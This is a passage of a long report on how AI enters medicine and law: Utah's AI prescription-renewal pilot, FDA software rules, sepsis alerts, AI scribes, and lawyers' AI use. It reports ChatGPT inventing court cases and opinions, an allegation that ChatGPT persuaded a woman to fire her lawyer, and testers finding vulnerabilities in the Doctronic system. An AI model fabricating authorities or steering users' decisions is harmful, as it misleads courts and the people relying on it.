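The doctors worked for Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size. The state has since started an independent review.

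When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case and usually disagreed with the first. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor thought so raises agreement with the AI from 91 to 97 per cent. This count favours the AI, because only the cases the first doctor had doubted got a second review. A fairer comparison is how often doctors agree with each other on the same cases. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that they do so about as often as they agree with the AI.

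Agreement is also a limited measure because the doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate using only the information the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem and the AI didn't ask the right question, the doctor would have approved the renewal too.

The pharmacy database makes this worse, because it shows which drugs a patient has collected but not their lab results, blood pressure or hospital visits. The office accepted in its memo that this matters most in long-term illness, which the trial covers, but noted that ordinary renewals often involve little information. Doctors covering for colleagues approve queues of requests without looking closely at each patient, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without asking the prescriber. The office decided that Doctronic should encourage patients to share their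 health records or have a free video appointment, but that patients could refuse both. A requirement would have shut out many of the people the trial was meant to help, since about 22 per cent of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is weak evidence of the AI's safety, because a doctor had approved every renewal. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

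### The doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and that each refill is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer works.

Officials refused the next day. They said that specialists had reviewed the plan before launch and that a trial in which a doctor approves every renewal already met the standard of care. They also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting. Their main argument applies only to phase one because doctors stop approving renewals in advance once phase two begins. The state has since formed a joint working group with the board.

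In a letter of 25 June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals in the later phases until independent evidence showed that they were safe. The college argued that high agreement with doctors isn't enough, because a study also has to look for important problems that the AI misses and for patients whom it wrongly refuses. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily, which could inflate the agreement figures if the reviewing doctors saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

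In response to the criticism, the office had Doctronic take flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, off the list. For three drugs that reduce clotting, the office also proposed questions about bleeding before every refill, a doctor's visit at about 90 days and reviews by a doctor twice a year after that. These rules should make the trial safer, but they also take up some of the doctors' time that the trial was supposed to save.

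The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped most claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It asked the company to delete the malpractice clause and not to apply the cap to renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who sits on Utah's advisory group for healthcare AI, had found the contract unclear about who would be accountable if an error hurt someone. The maker of the eye-screening device had settled this question by accepting liability.

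The biggest legal risk to the trial is that its AI may count as a medical device. States license doctors, but the FDA regulates devices, and a state can't waive federal law. Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to the states. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that the tool meets the FDA's definition of a device. He adds that a bill in Congress would let AI prescribe with a state's approval, which suggests that current law is at best unsettled.

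The FDA has not stepped in. It told the Associated Press that it had not authorised any AI chatbots but wanted to encourage innovation while keeping patients safe (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked for the FDA's permission. A later administration could take a stricter view and stop the trial, regardless of Utah's results.

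### From renewals to first prescriptions

In the summer of 2026, seven months after the announcement, the trial was still in phase one, although Doctronic expected to move to automated renewals soon. The trial's original twelve months ended in late October, so it could continue after that only with an extension.

Utah has approved other trials without waiting for the result of the first. In April it let a second company, Legion Health, renew psychiatric drugs for stable patients who already have a psychiatrist. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* describes Legion Health's limits as tighter than Doctronic's. In October the state added three more trials, only one of which had begun by 8 October. In one of the three, August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and in another, Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for women who need pelvic floor therapy.

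The third company, Nolla Health, goes further because its AI writes first prescriptions. Adults with mild or moderate acne send photos of their faces and answer questions, and the software picks from a fixed set of creams and other skin treatments. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and doctors check its decisions daily. After that, they check a weekly sample. The trial runs until October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Acne creams are a low-risk place to start, but Nolla's AI can act alone after fewer than half as many supervised patients as Doctronic's.

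Utah's new trials have had outside evaluators from the start (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*), and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Officials have asked the medical board to help them assess about 40 more proposals. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

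### What a forecaster can take from one state

Utah's trial is good evidence that the legal part of the lag can be short when a government wants it to be. The state passed its law in 2024, signed the agreement in October 2025 and had a working service within about two months. It did this by approving the service first and gathering evidence afterwards, the reverse of the usual order, as regulators also did with some emergency approvals during Covid-19. Before launch, Doctronic's main published evidence was a study by its own scientists of 500 telehealth consultations, in which the AI's diagnosis matched the doctor's 81 per cent of the time. That study didn't test renewals, so it can't be used to date when AI became able to handle them. Bressman thinks Utah should have asked for data on refills first.

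But legal permission didn't bring quick growth. The founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the service in its first year. Seven months in, the trial was still in a phase designed for 250. Either few patients had signed up or officials were being careful. Either way, a forecaster who counted adoption from the January announcement would have been far too early.

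With full automation in phase three, doctors would still review roughly a third of requests if the AI behaved as it did in the first five months. They would see the 28 in every 100 that it passes on, plus a small sample of the rest. If Doctronic removed the unnecessary escalations without adding mistakes, the share would fall to about a quarter, but the extra visits for higher-risk drugs would push it back up.

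The trial is much too small to say anything about rare harms. Suppose that phase two goes perfectly and none of its 1,000 patients suffers a serious harm from a renewal. The true rate *p* could still be above zero, and statisticians usually take as its upper limit the value at which so clean a result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1 - p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{1000} = 0.3\%$$

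At that rate, 60 people in every 20,000 would suffer serious harm. Phase one can't narrow the range, because a doctor checks each renewal before it can hurt anyone. Phase three could narrow it, but only if someone notices the harm and connects it to the renewal.

Utah's experience is also hard to generalise to other states. Doctronic chose Utah partly because its sandbox was the most developed, so Utah's dates are closer to the earliest any state could manage than to a typical state's. Iowa's early adoption of hybrid maize would have been a poor guide to adoption in Alabama for a similar reason. The patients also chose to take part, and those comfortable renewing a prescription with a chatbot may be healthier or better organised than others.

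Dating the impact of AI renewals would require a measurable change in an outcome such as the number of people who run out of their medicine. Doctors and officials often cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their drugs as prescribed, and Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulties in getting the prescription. Utah hasn't yet shown that its trial reduces either figure. After three months the office had only anecdotes about benefits, such as help in several languages and at any hour, because it had scheduled most of the outcome measures for later phases.

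## Hospital software and chatbots that needed no approval

While Doctronic's doctors were checking a chatbot's prescription renewals one at a time, other American doctors were using AI to write up their appointments, and their hospitals hadn't asked any regulator for permission. US law exempts much medical software from medical device rules. Hospitals have adopted some of this software quickly, and outside researchers have sometimes tested it only after years of use.

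### Where the FDA draws the line

Congress set the current boundary in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some software out of the legal definition of a device. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA explains how it applies the law to software that helps professionals make medical decisions. Such software escapes the device rules only if it meets four conditions:

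1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as lab results, discharge summaries and published guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional see the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

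Products that read scans or photographs of the eye fail the first condition. Software that advises patients directly fails the third, and the FDA still applies its device policies to it. Software that meets all the conditions needs no authorisation, so the FDA's list of authorised devices leaves out a lot of the AI in hospitals.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA relaxed its enforcement of the third condition. Software that gives one specific answer generally fails this condition, because a single answer looks more like an instruction than advice. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against such software when only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy, which the agency calls enforcement discretion, leaves the law unchanged, so a later administration could presumably start enforcing the rules again.

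Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the 2022 version went further than the statute. The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote innovation in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the revised guidance never mentions AI and that the FDA skipped public comment, which is unusual for a change of this size.

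The FDA will not oversee a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but it still intends to oversee the same program as a device if it predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours.

### Epic's sepsis warnings

Hospital sepsis alerts look like devices by the logic of that example, since they also warn of an emergency that may be hours away. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages organs. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to miss. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals used it as a feature of their record system.

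The best-known outside test is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021 by Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan. It covers 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model scored the first higher 63 per cent of the time, while chance would give 50 per cent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent.

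At the alert level the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. It also raised alerts on 6,971 hospital stays, nearly one in five. Only about 843 of those involved sepsis, so roughly seven alerts in eight were false. The model added even less to what doctors were already doing, flagging 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

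Much of the gap between the two accuracy figures comes from what each side counted as a prediction. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic had in essence trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could be counted as correct for "predicting" sepsis a doctor already suspected. Singh's team excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. He didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong on its own terms, but hospitals buy an alert to catch cases their doctors haven't noticed.

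Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, using a different kind of model that each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, with the old version running silently alongside for comparison, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026).

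| Measure, across the four health systems | First version (2018) | Second version (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with alerts set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version did better at every site, but most of the patients it flags still don't have sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60 per cent of cases also ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

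About four years passed between the second version's release and this first large test at several health systems. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after Singh's team published its results. The 2026 study wasn't designed to measure whether the alerts reduce deaths, so it can't show when any impact began either.

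Sepsis alerts spread so widely partly because they come with software that hospitals already own, so much of the integration is already done. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports federal figures showing that 71 per cent of American hospitals used predictive AI inside their record systems in 2024. The share was 90 per cent among hospitals with the leading supplier's records and 50 per cent among the others.

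### AI scribes

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the visit note, which the doctor then edits. A scribe that does only this isn't intended to diagnose or treat anyone, so it falls outside the FDA's device rules.

Hospitals adopted AI scribes quickly. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) counts 1,744 adopters among the 2,784 American hospitals that used Epic's records software in June 2025, or 62.6 per cent. The count is generous, because it includes hospitals that were still installing a scribe and treats every hospital in a health system as an adopter if the system had adopted one. Still, according to *Beyond human ears*, more than 7,000 physicians at one large health system used scribes in over 2.5 million patient encounters within 14 months. AI eye exams have spread far less, even though the FDA approved them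 and Medicare set a price for them.

As with hybrid maize, the share of people who have adopted the tools is well above the share of work done with them. Vanderbilt University's *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) describes a health system that gave an ambient scribe to everybody at once. By the end of March 2025, 1,223 clinicians had tried it, and it had contributed to 20.1 per cent of visit notes.

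The first randomised trials came out in late 2025, after more than half of Epic's hospitals had signed up. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly assigned 238 physicians to use Microsoft's scribe, a rival called Nabla or their usual methods for two months. Nabla cut the time spent on notes by 9.5 per cent relative to the control group. Microsoft's scribe made no significant difference.

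Nabla's measured time saving is small. 24x7's *Evidence Grows, AI Scribe Accuracy Concerns Remain* reports that Nabla users saved 41 seconds a note, while the control group, which had no scribe, saved 18. That 23-second difference would save a doctor with 20 patients about eight minutes a day. But the doctors used Nabla in only 29.5 per cent of visits, so the saving on each note it drafted was probably larger.

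Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned 66 practitioners at the University of Wisconsin to get an AI scribe called Abridge in the first, seventh or thirteenth week. Time on notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. The summary by Rethinking Clinical Trials, *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), also gives a saving of 30 minutes a day in work outside working hours. When Afshar and Baumann removed the most extreme 3 per cent of observations, that saving dropped to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant.

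*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarises a larger study without random assignment that points to a similar time saving. The 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes spent 16 minutes less on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patients than colleagues who didn't. Both trials also found signs of less burnout. Rebecca Mishuris, the larger study's senior author, told Mass General Brigham in *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* that such modest savings probably can't explain all of the fall in burnout seen in earlier research. Participants knew whether they had a scribe, which may have influenced their answers. It's also plausible that clinicians have a better day when they can look at the patient instead of a keyboard, even if they work just as long.

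The evidence on errors is less encouraging. Physicians in the UCLA trial said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and the researchers recorded one mild adverse event. RT Magazine's *AI Scribe Tools Inferior to Human Clinician Notes* describes a 2026 study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five visits. Thirty raters, who didn't know who or what had written each note, scored the human notes higher in all five cases. The study probably overstates the quality of clinicians' everyday notes, because the participants knew they were in a study and had no patients waiting. It also leaves out the doctor's edits to the AI's draft, which are the main safeguard against errors but use up some of the time the scribe saves.

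AI scribes have already affected the workers who provide virtual scribe services. After its trial, the Wisconsin system extended the AI to 556 practitioners. The number using virtual scribes fell from 250 to 35, and costs fell by $4.4 million. No law reserves note-taking for a licensed person, so the switch depended only on the software's price and quality.

### Chatbots without anybody's review

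Doctors and patients can also use a general chatbot on their phones without a hospital installing it. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 doctors, 81 per cent used AI at work, up from 38 per cent in 2023 (O'Reilly, 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*). TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* gives 72 per cent of 2,051 doctors for the same survey, so the exact level is uncertain. The most common use was summarising research, at 39 per cent, while 17 per cent used AI to help with diagnosis.

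Employers have approved much of that use. Unapproved use, which no employer or regulator has reviewed, is harder to measure because people have to admit to it. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* covers a December 2025 survey of 518 health workers. Seventeen per cent had used an unauthorised tool, and one in ten had used one for direct patient care. Wolters Kluwer, which ran the survey, sells approved AI tools to hospitals and so gains from alarm about unauthorised ones. But some respondents may have kept quiet about breaking their employer's rules.

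Patients don't need approval to ask a chatbot about their health. The health research organisation KFF (2026) found in March that 32 per cent of American adults had asked AI about their health in the past year, and 13 per cent had at some point given it personal medical information such as test results. Sixteen per cent had used it in the past year to help decide whether to seek medical care. Of those who asked about physical health, 58 per cent later saw a doctor or other provider about it. By June, KFF put monthly use at 29 per cent, up from 17 per cent two years earlier.

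Deciding whether a symptom needs a doctor is a medical judgement, and a company that sold patients software for that purpose could expect questions from the FDA. But the legal definition of a device depends on a product's intended use, and a general chatbot is intended for nearly any use. About one in five people who used AI for health gave the cost of a doctor as a major reason, so for some of them the alternative was probably no advice.

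### A separate lag for each function

The FDA also gives two examples from radiology that it treats differently. It won't enforce the device rules for a program that takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a recommended diagnosis for the radiologist to revise. A program that finds the abnormality in the scan itself is a device. Both programs could contribute to the same report, but the first function can spread within months while the second may take years. A single forecast for "AI in radiology" would average the two and describe neither accurately.

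Forecasters can learn more by asking what the software does and who has the final say. Software that diagnoses without supervision takes much longer to deploy than software that drafts for a professional who can correct the draft. Companies can also see this, which gives them a reason to design products that fall just short of needing approval. The FDA's change in January gives them more room to do so.

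Exemption from approval alone doesn't guarantee fast adoption. AI scribes also save time for the people who choose them, and money matters even for tools that need no approval. In the adoption study, uptake was 70 per cent among nonprofit hospitals and 29 per cent among for-profit ones, after adjusting for size, location and other differences.

Exempt software can also go into use without any evidence that it works, and it is tested afterward only if a hospital or university chooses to do so. Wide use is therefore a poor sign that the software works. Epic's first sepsis model was running in hundreds of hospitals while, at the University of Michigan, it missed two thirds of the cases. Routine use of AI to predict sepsis therefore came before the capability date.

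## Lawyers, courts and AI-written filings

Law has no equivalent of the FDA, so no regulator tested ChatGPT before lawyers started using it, and legal publishers can sell AI research tools without approval. Instead, courts and bar associations license lawyers and punish them if their work is bad enough. AI can therefore reach law offices as quickly as AI scribes reached hospitals. The legal limits depend on who uses it and whose case they use it on.

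### Who may give advice and who answers for a filing

American states, with a few exceptions, let only licensed lawyers practise law for other people. Definitions of legal practice vary, but they usually cover advising someone about their own case, drafting documents for it and speaking for them in court. Anyone else who does this commits the unauthorised practice of law, which many states treat as a crime. People may represent themselves, and American courts call those who do *pro se* litigants. The rules in England and Wales are looser. They reserve a short list of activities, including conducting a lawsuit, for authorised people, and let anyone give ordinary legal advice.

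The Stanford law professor David Engstrom says in Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026) that licensing protects consumers from bad legal services, but that it also limits how many people can get help and can prop up lawyers' earnings.

Legislators wrote the rules against unauthorised practice of law with human advisers in mind, and it's unclear how they apply to chatbots. In March 2026 an insurer sued OpenAI for unauthorised practice, alleging that ChatGPT convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. If the insurer wins, any company whose chatbot discusses users' legal problems could face the same claim.

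A lawyer who uses AI remains responsible for the result. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that their arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. In 2024 the American Bar Association applied lawyers' existing duties to AI in its Formal Opinion 512. The DC Bar lists these duties as competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, supervision and fees. The opinion sets no fixed amount of checking, because the amount needed depends on the tool and the task.

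Lawyers remain responsible for their filings when they use a specialist AI tool. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, describes a federal appeals case from April 2026 in which a lawyer used CoCounsel, the AI assistant from the legal publisher Westlaw. The court warned that the risk of errors remains even when a trusted company supplies the tool.

Rule 11 in effect requires a human to sign off on filings, but it is less restrictive than Medicare's rule that a physician must make the final reading of a scan. A senior lawyer can sign a brief drafted by a machine, just as senior lawyers have always signed briefs drafted by their juniors.

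### How many lawyers use AI

Estimates of AI use range from about half of lawyers to nearly all, mostly because the surveys count different things. The State Bar of Texas (2026) asked its members whether they use AI, while Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports how often 395 lawyers at firms use it. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) covers more than 700 lawyers, and its *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) covers large firms. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) reports results from Clio, which sells software to law firms.

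| Survey | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State Bar of Texas | Any use by a lawyer | 62%, up from 30% in 2024 |
| Law360, lawyers at firms | At least once a week | 70% |
| Law360, lawyers at firms | Three or more times a week | 47%, up from 27% a year earlier |
| Bloomberg Law, lawyers | Any use at work | 83% |
| Clio, solo lawyers and small firms | Adoption of AI | 71% of solos, 75% of small firms |
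| Bloomberg Law, firms with 500 or more lawyers | Use of AI tools made for lawyers | All 40 firms that answered |

Lawyers who are interested in AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about it, so actual use may be lower than the surveys found. This bias is less likely to explain the growth in use, since the Texas and Law360 surveys each found it by repeating their own questions. The best sign of routine use is using AI three or more times a week, which nearly half of the firm lawyers in Law360's sample were doing by January 2026.

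Most legal work done with AI is modest. Lawyers told Law360 that they mainly use it for research, correspondence, and writing and summarising documents. Among Texas lawyers who use AI, 63 per cent use ChatGPT and 30 per cent use Westlaw's tools. Many lawyers get little guidance from their employers. In a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals cited by the North Carolina Bar Association, 43 per cent said their firm had no AI policy and no plans for one, and only 9 per cent had a written policy that the firm enforced. Some lawyers use AI without approval, as also happens in hospitals.

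Lawyers were using AI for research before it could match them at the task. In an October 2025 test by the benchmarking company Vals AI, ChatGPT scored 80 per cent on legal research questions and human lawyers scored 71 per cent, according to DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*. Writing a whole brief is harder. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. On that evidence, the capability date for legal research is about late 2025, and AI had not yet reached that level for whole briefs.

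### Hours, fees and staff

Law firms were billing more hours and employing more lawyers in early 2026, whereas we would expect at least one of these to fall if AI were replacing lawyers. Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026) reports that demand, measured in billable hours, rose by 2.7 per cent over a year, while productivity, measured in billable hours per lawyer, fell by 0.4 per cent. The number of lawyers must therefore have grown by about 3 per cent (1.027 ÷ 0.996 ≈ 1.031). Billing rates rose by 7 per cent.

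Longer-run figures show the same pattern. LawSites (2026) reports that the average midsized firm and the average firm ranked 101st to 200th by revenue have each increased their headcount by more than 8 per cent since January 2023. It also gives a reason why AI hasn't reduced revenue. Firms collect only about 86 per cent of the value of junior lawyers' time, because they write off hours that clients wouldn't accept. AI can take over this unpaid work first without reducing what the firm collects.

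Hourly billing is probably a bigger obstacle to change than any rule about signatures. If a solo lawyer charges $300 an hour and AI cuts a ten-hour job to seven hours, the fee falls from $3,000 to $2,100, and the lawyer loses income unless other work fills the three hours. Clio found that 86 per cent of solo lawyers and 78 per cent of small firms hadn't changed their prices to account for AI, and only about a third reported higher revenue from AI. Only 6 per cent of respondents in the 1,300-person survey said that clients were explicitly pushing for AI-related savings.

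Hiring shows a few signs of change. LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) reports that the firm Cooley was recruiting for 14 technology jobs in September. That is one firm, though, and a fall in junior hiring might not show up in total headcount for years.

### Fabricated citations

In 2023 two New York lawyers opposed an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim with a brief that cited at least six cases ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly for standing by the fake cases, and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

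Willison (2025) had hoped that the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, but it didn't. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, has since built a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few decisions in which the court suspected AI but couldn't confirm it. Most of the decisions involve fake citations.

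| Date | Cases in the database | Count given by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 116 | Willison |
| December 2025 | 712 | Ochsner |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

The December count comes from Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, and the latest count from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Charlotin started the list only in April 2025, so part of its early growth came from his finding older cases.

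Vaquill analysed the 1,492 American entries in October 2026 and found that 885, or 59 per cent, involved self-represented litigants and 587 involved lawyers. Lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases. Where lawyers had to pay money, the median amount was $3,000. Some penalties are much heavier. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months, and suggested it might have been more lenient if they had admitted to using AI.

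Other countries have the same problem. By October, the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had listed 100 confirmed or suspected British cases. In a later case, a senior crown prosecutor cited an invented precedent to the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search, which means a lawyer can now rely on AI without having decided to use it.

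New cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, but that number will rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. He mostly credits better AI models and tools. Lawyers were using AI more often over the same period, so if he is right, better technology did more to reduce cases than three years of fines.

The fall doesn't mean that AI-written filings have become reliable. Free software can check whether a case exists, but as Hicks points out, somebody still has to read it to see whether it supports the argument. A judge is less likely to notice a misdescribed real case than an invented one. Charlotin's count also leaves out inventions that no court caught, though he doubts there are many.

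### More people in court without a lawyer

For about twenty years, self-represented people accounted for roughly 11 per cent of federal civil cases in the United States, excluding prisoners' cases. Anand Shah and Joshua Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share was still 11.4 per cent in the 2023 financial year, then rose to 14.5 per cent in 2024 and 16.8 per cent in 2025. The number of self-represented cases rose to 41,490, from an average of 23,210 before 2023. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found nearly the same rise in a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings. By the last quarter of the 2025 financial year, the share was 22.3 per cent.

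Neither study can prove that AI caused the increase, because everyone got ChatGPT at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. But the pattern fits AI. The increase was large in civil rights, foreclosure and other cases where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, and almost absent in patent and securities cases. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026.

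Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Household debt has grown, and people who fall behind get sued and can't afford a lawyer. Federal agencies also brought fewer cases on the public's behalf in 2025, leaving individuals to bring their own. AI detectors make mistakes, especially on the writing of people whose first language isn't English.

Debt lawsuits are a poor explanation because the people sued over debts are defendants, and Shah and Levy found that almost all the growth came from plaintiffs. The number of cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell slightly. The retreat of federal agencies may explain part of the jump in 2025, but the share had already risen a year earlier. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints written before ChatGPT, so false alarms can't account for 18 per cent. It may miss AI text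 that people have rewritten, which would make the true share higher. AI probably explains a large part of the growth, though nobody can say how much.

Cohen-Sasson compared complaints that showed signs of AI drafting with other complaints that litigants wrote without a court template. Those with signs of AI cited more law, but courts dismissed them more often (61.1 per cent against 53.6 per cent), and the litigants who filed them were no more likely to win. People with weaker cases may be more likely to use AI, so the gap doesn't show that AI made their cases worse.

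Shah and Levy found that by mid-2025, self-represented cases generated 158 per cent more docket entries per court in their first six months than before AI. These entries are the motions, responses and orders that somebody has to read or write. Cases took no longer to finish, but federal courts can't add judges to handle the extra work unless Congress creates the posts.

### Firms and arbitrators with permission to use AI

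In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm built around an AI system that helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The software drafts court documents and letters, with letters starting at £2 each, and the client approves each step. It can't suggest case law, which the regulator considered a high-risk area for language models. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the regulator can discipline them, as at any other law firm.

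The Utah Supreme Court opened a sandbox for legal services in 2020, separately from the state office that later waived rules for AI prescriptions. Approved companies can offer legal help in ways the ordinary rules forbid, and they report complaints. In 2021, Arizona abolished its ban on non-lawyers owning law firms, and by 2025 it had licensed more than 100 firms with non-lawyer owners, including an arm of the accounting company KPMG. These reforms make it easier for technology companies to invest in legal services, but owning a law firm doesn't allow a technology company to have software act as a lawyer.

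Arbitration, in which the two sides agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, allows AI a larger role. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. The software analyses the claims and drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it and issues the award. Both sides must opt in. The association may have kept a person in charge of the final decision because a losing party could otherwise ask a court to throw the award out.

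### Whether the rules slow AI down or move it elsewhere

Sign-off rules require a lawyer in every case where one person acts for another, and checking AI's work uses up some of the time it saves. The rules might therefore be delaying the replacement of lawyers, but one signature can cover the work of a whole team. If AI could do the work of three junior lawyers, Rule 11 wouldn't stop a firm from employing three fewer. Firms have kept hiring, which suggests that hourly billing, growing demand and the limits of the tools have mattered more so far. The rules would become the main obstacle if clients wanted no lawyer at all.

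The other possibility is that the rules push AI use towards people whom nobody supervises. Shah and Levy's model of the decision to hire a lawyer helps here. A person with a claim worth pursuing hires a lawyer if the price *p* is no higher than the lawyer's value to them, *V*:

$$V = (Y_R - Y_P) + c$$

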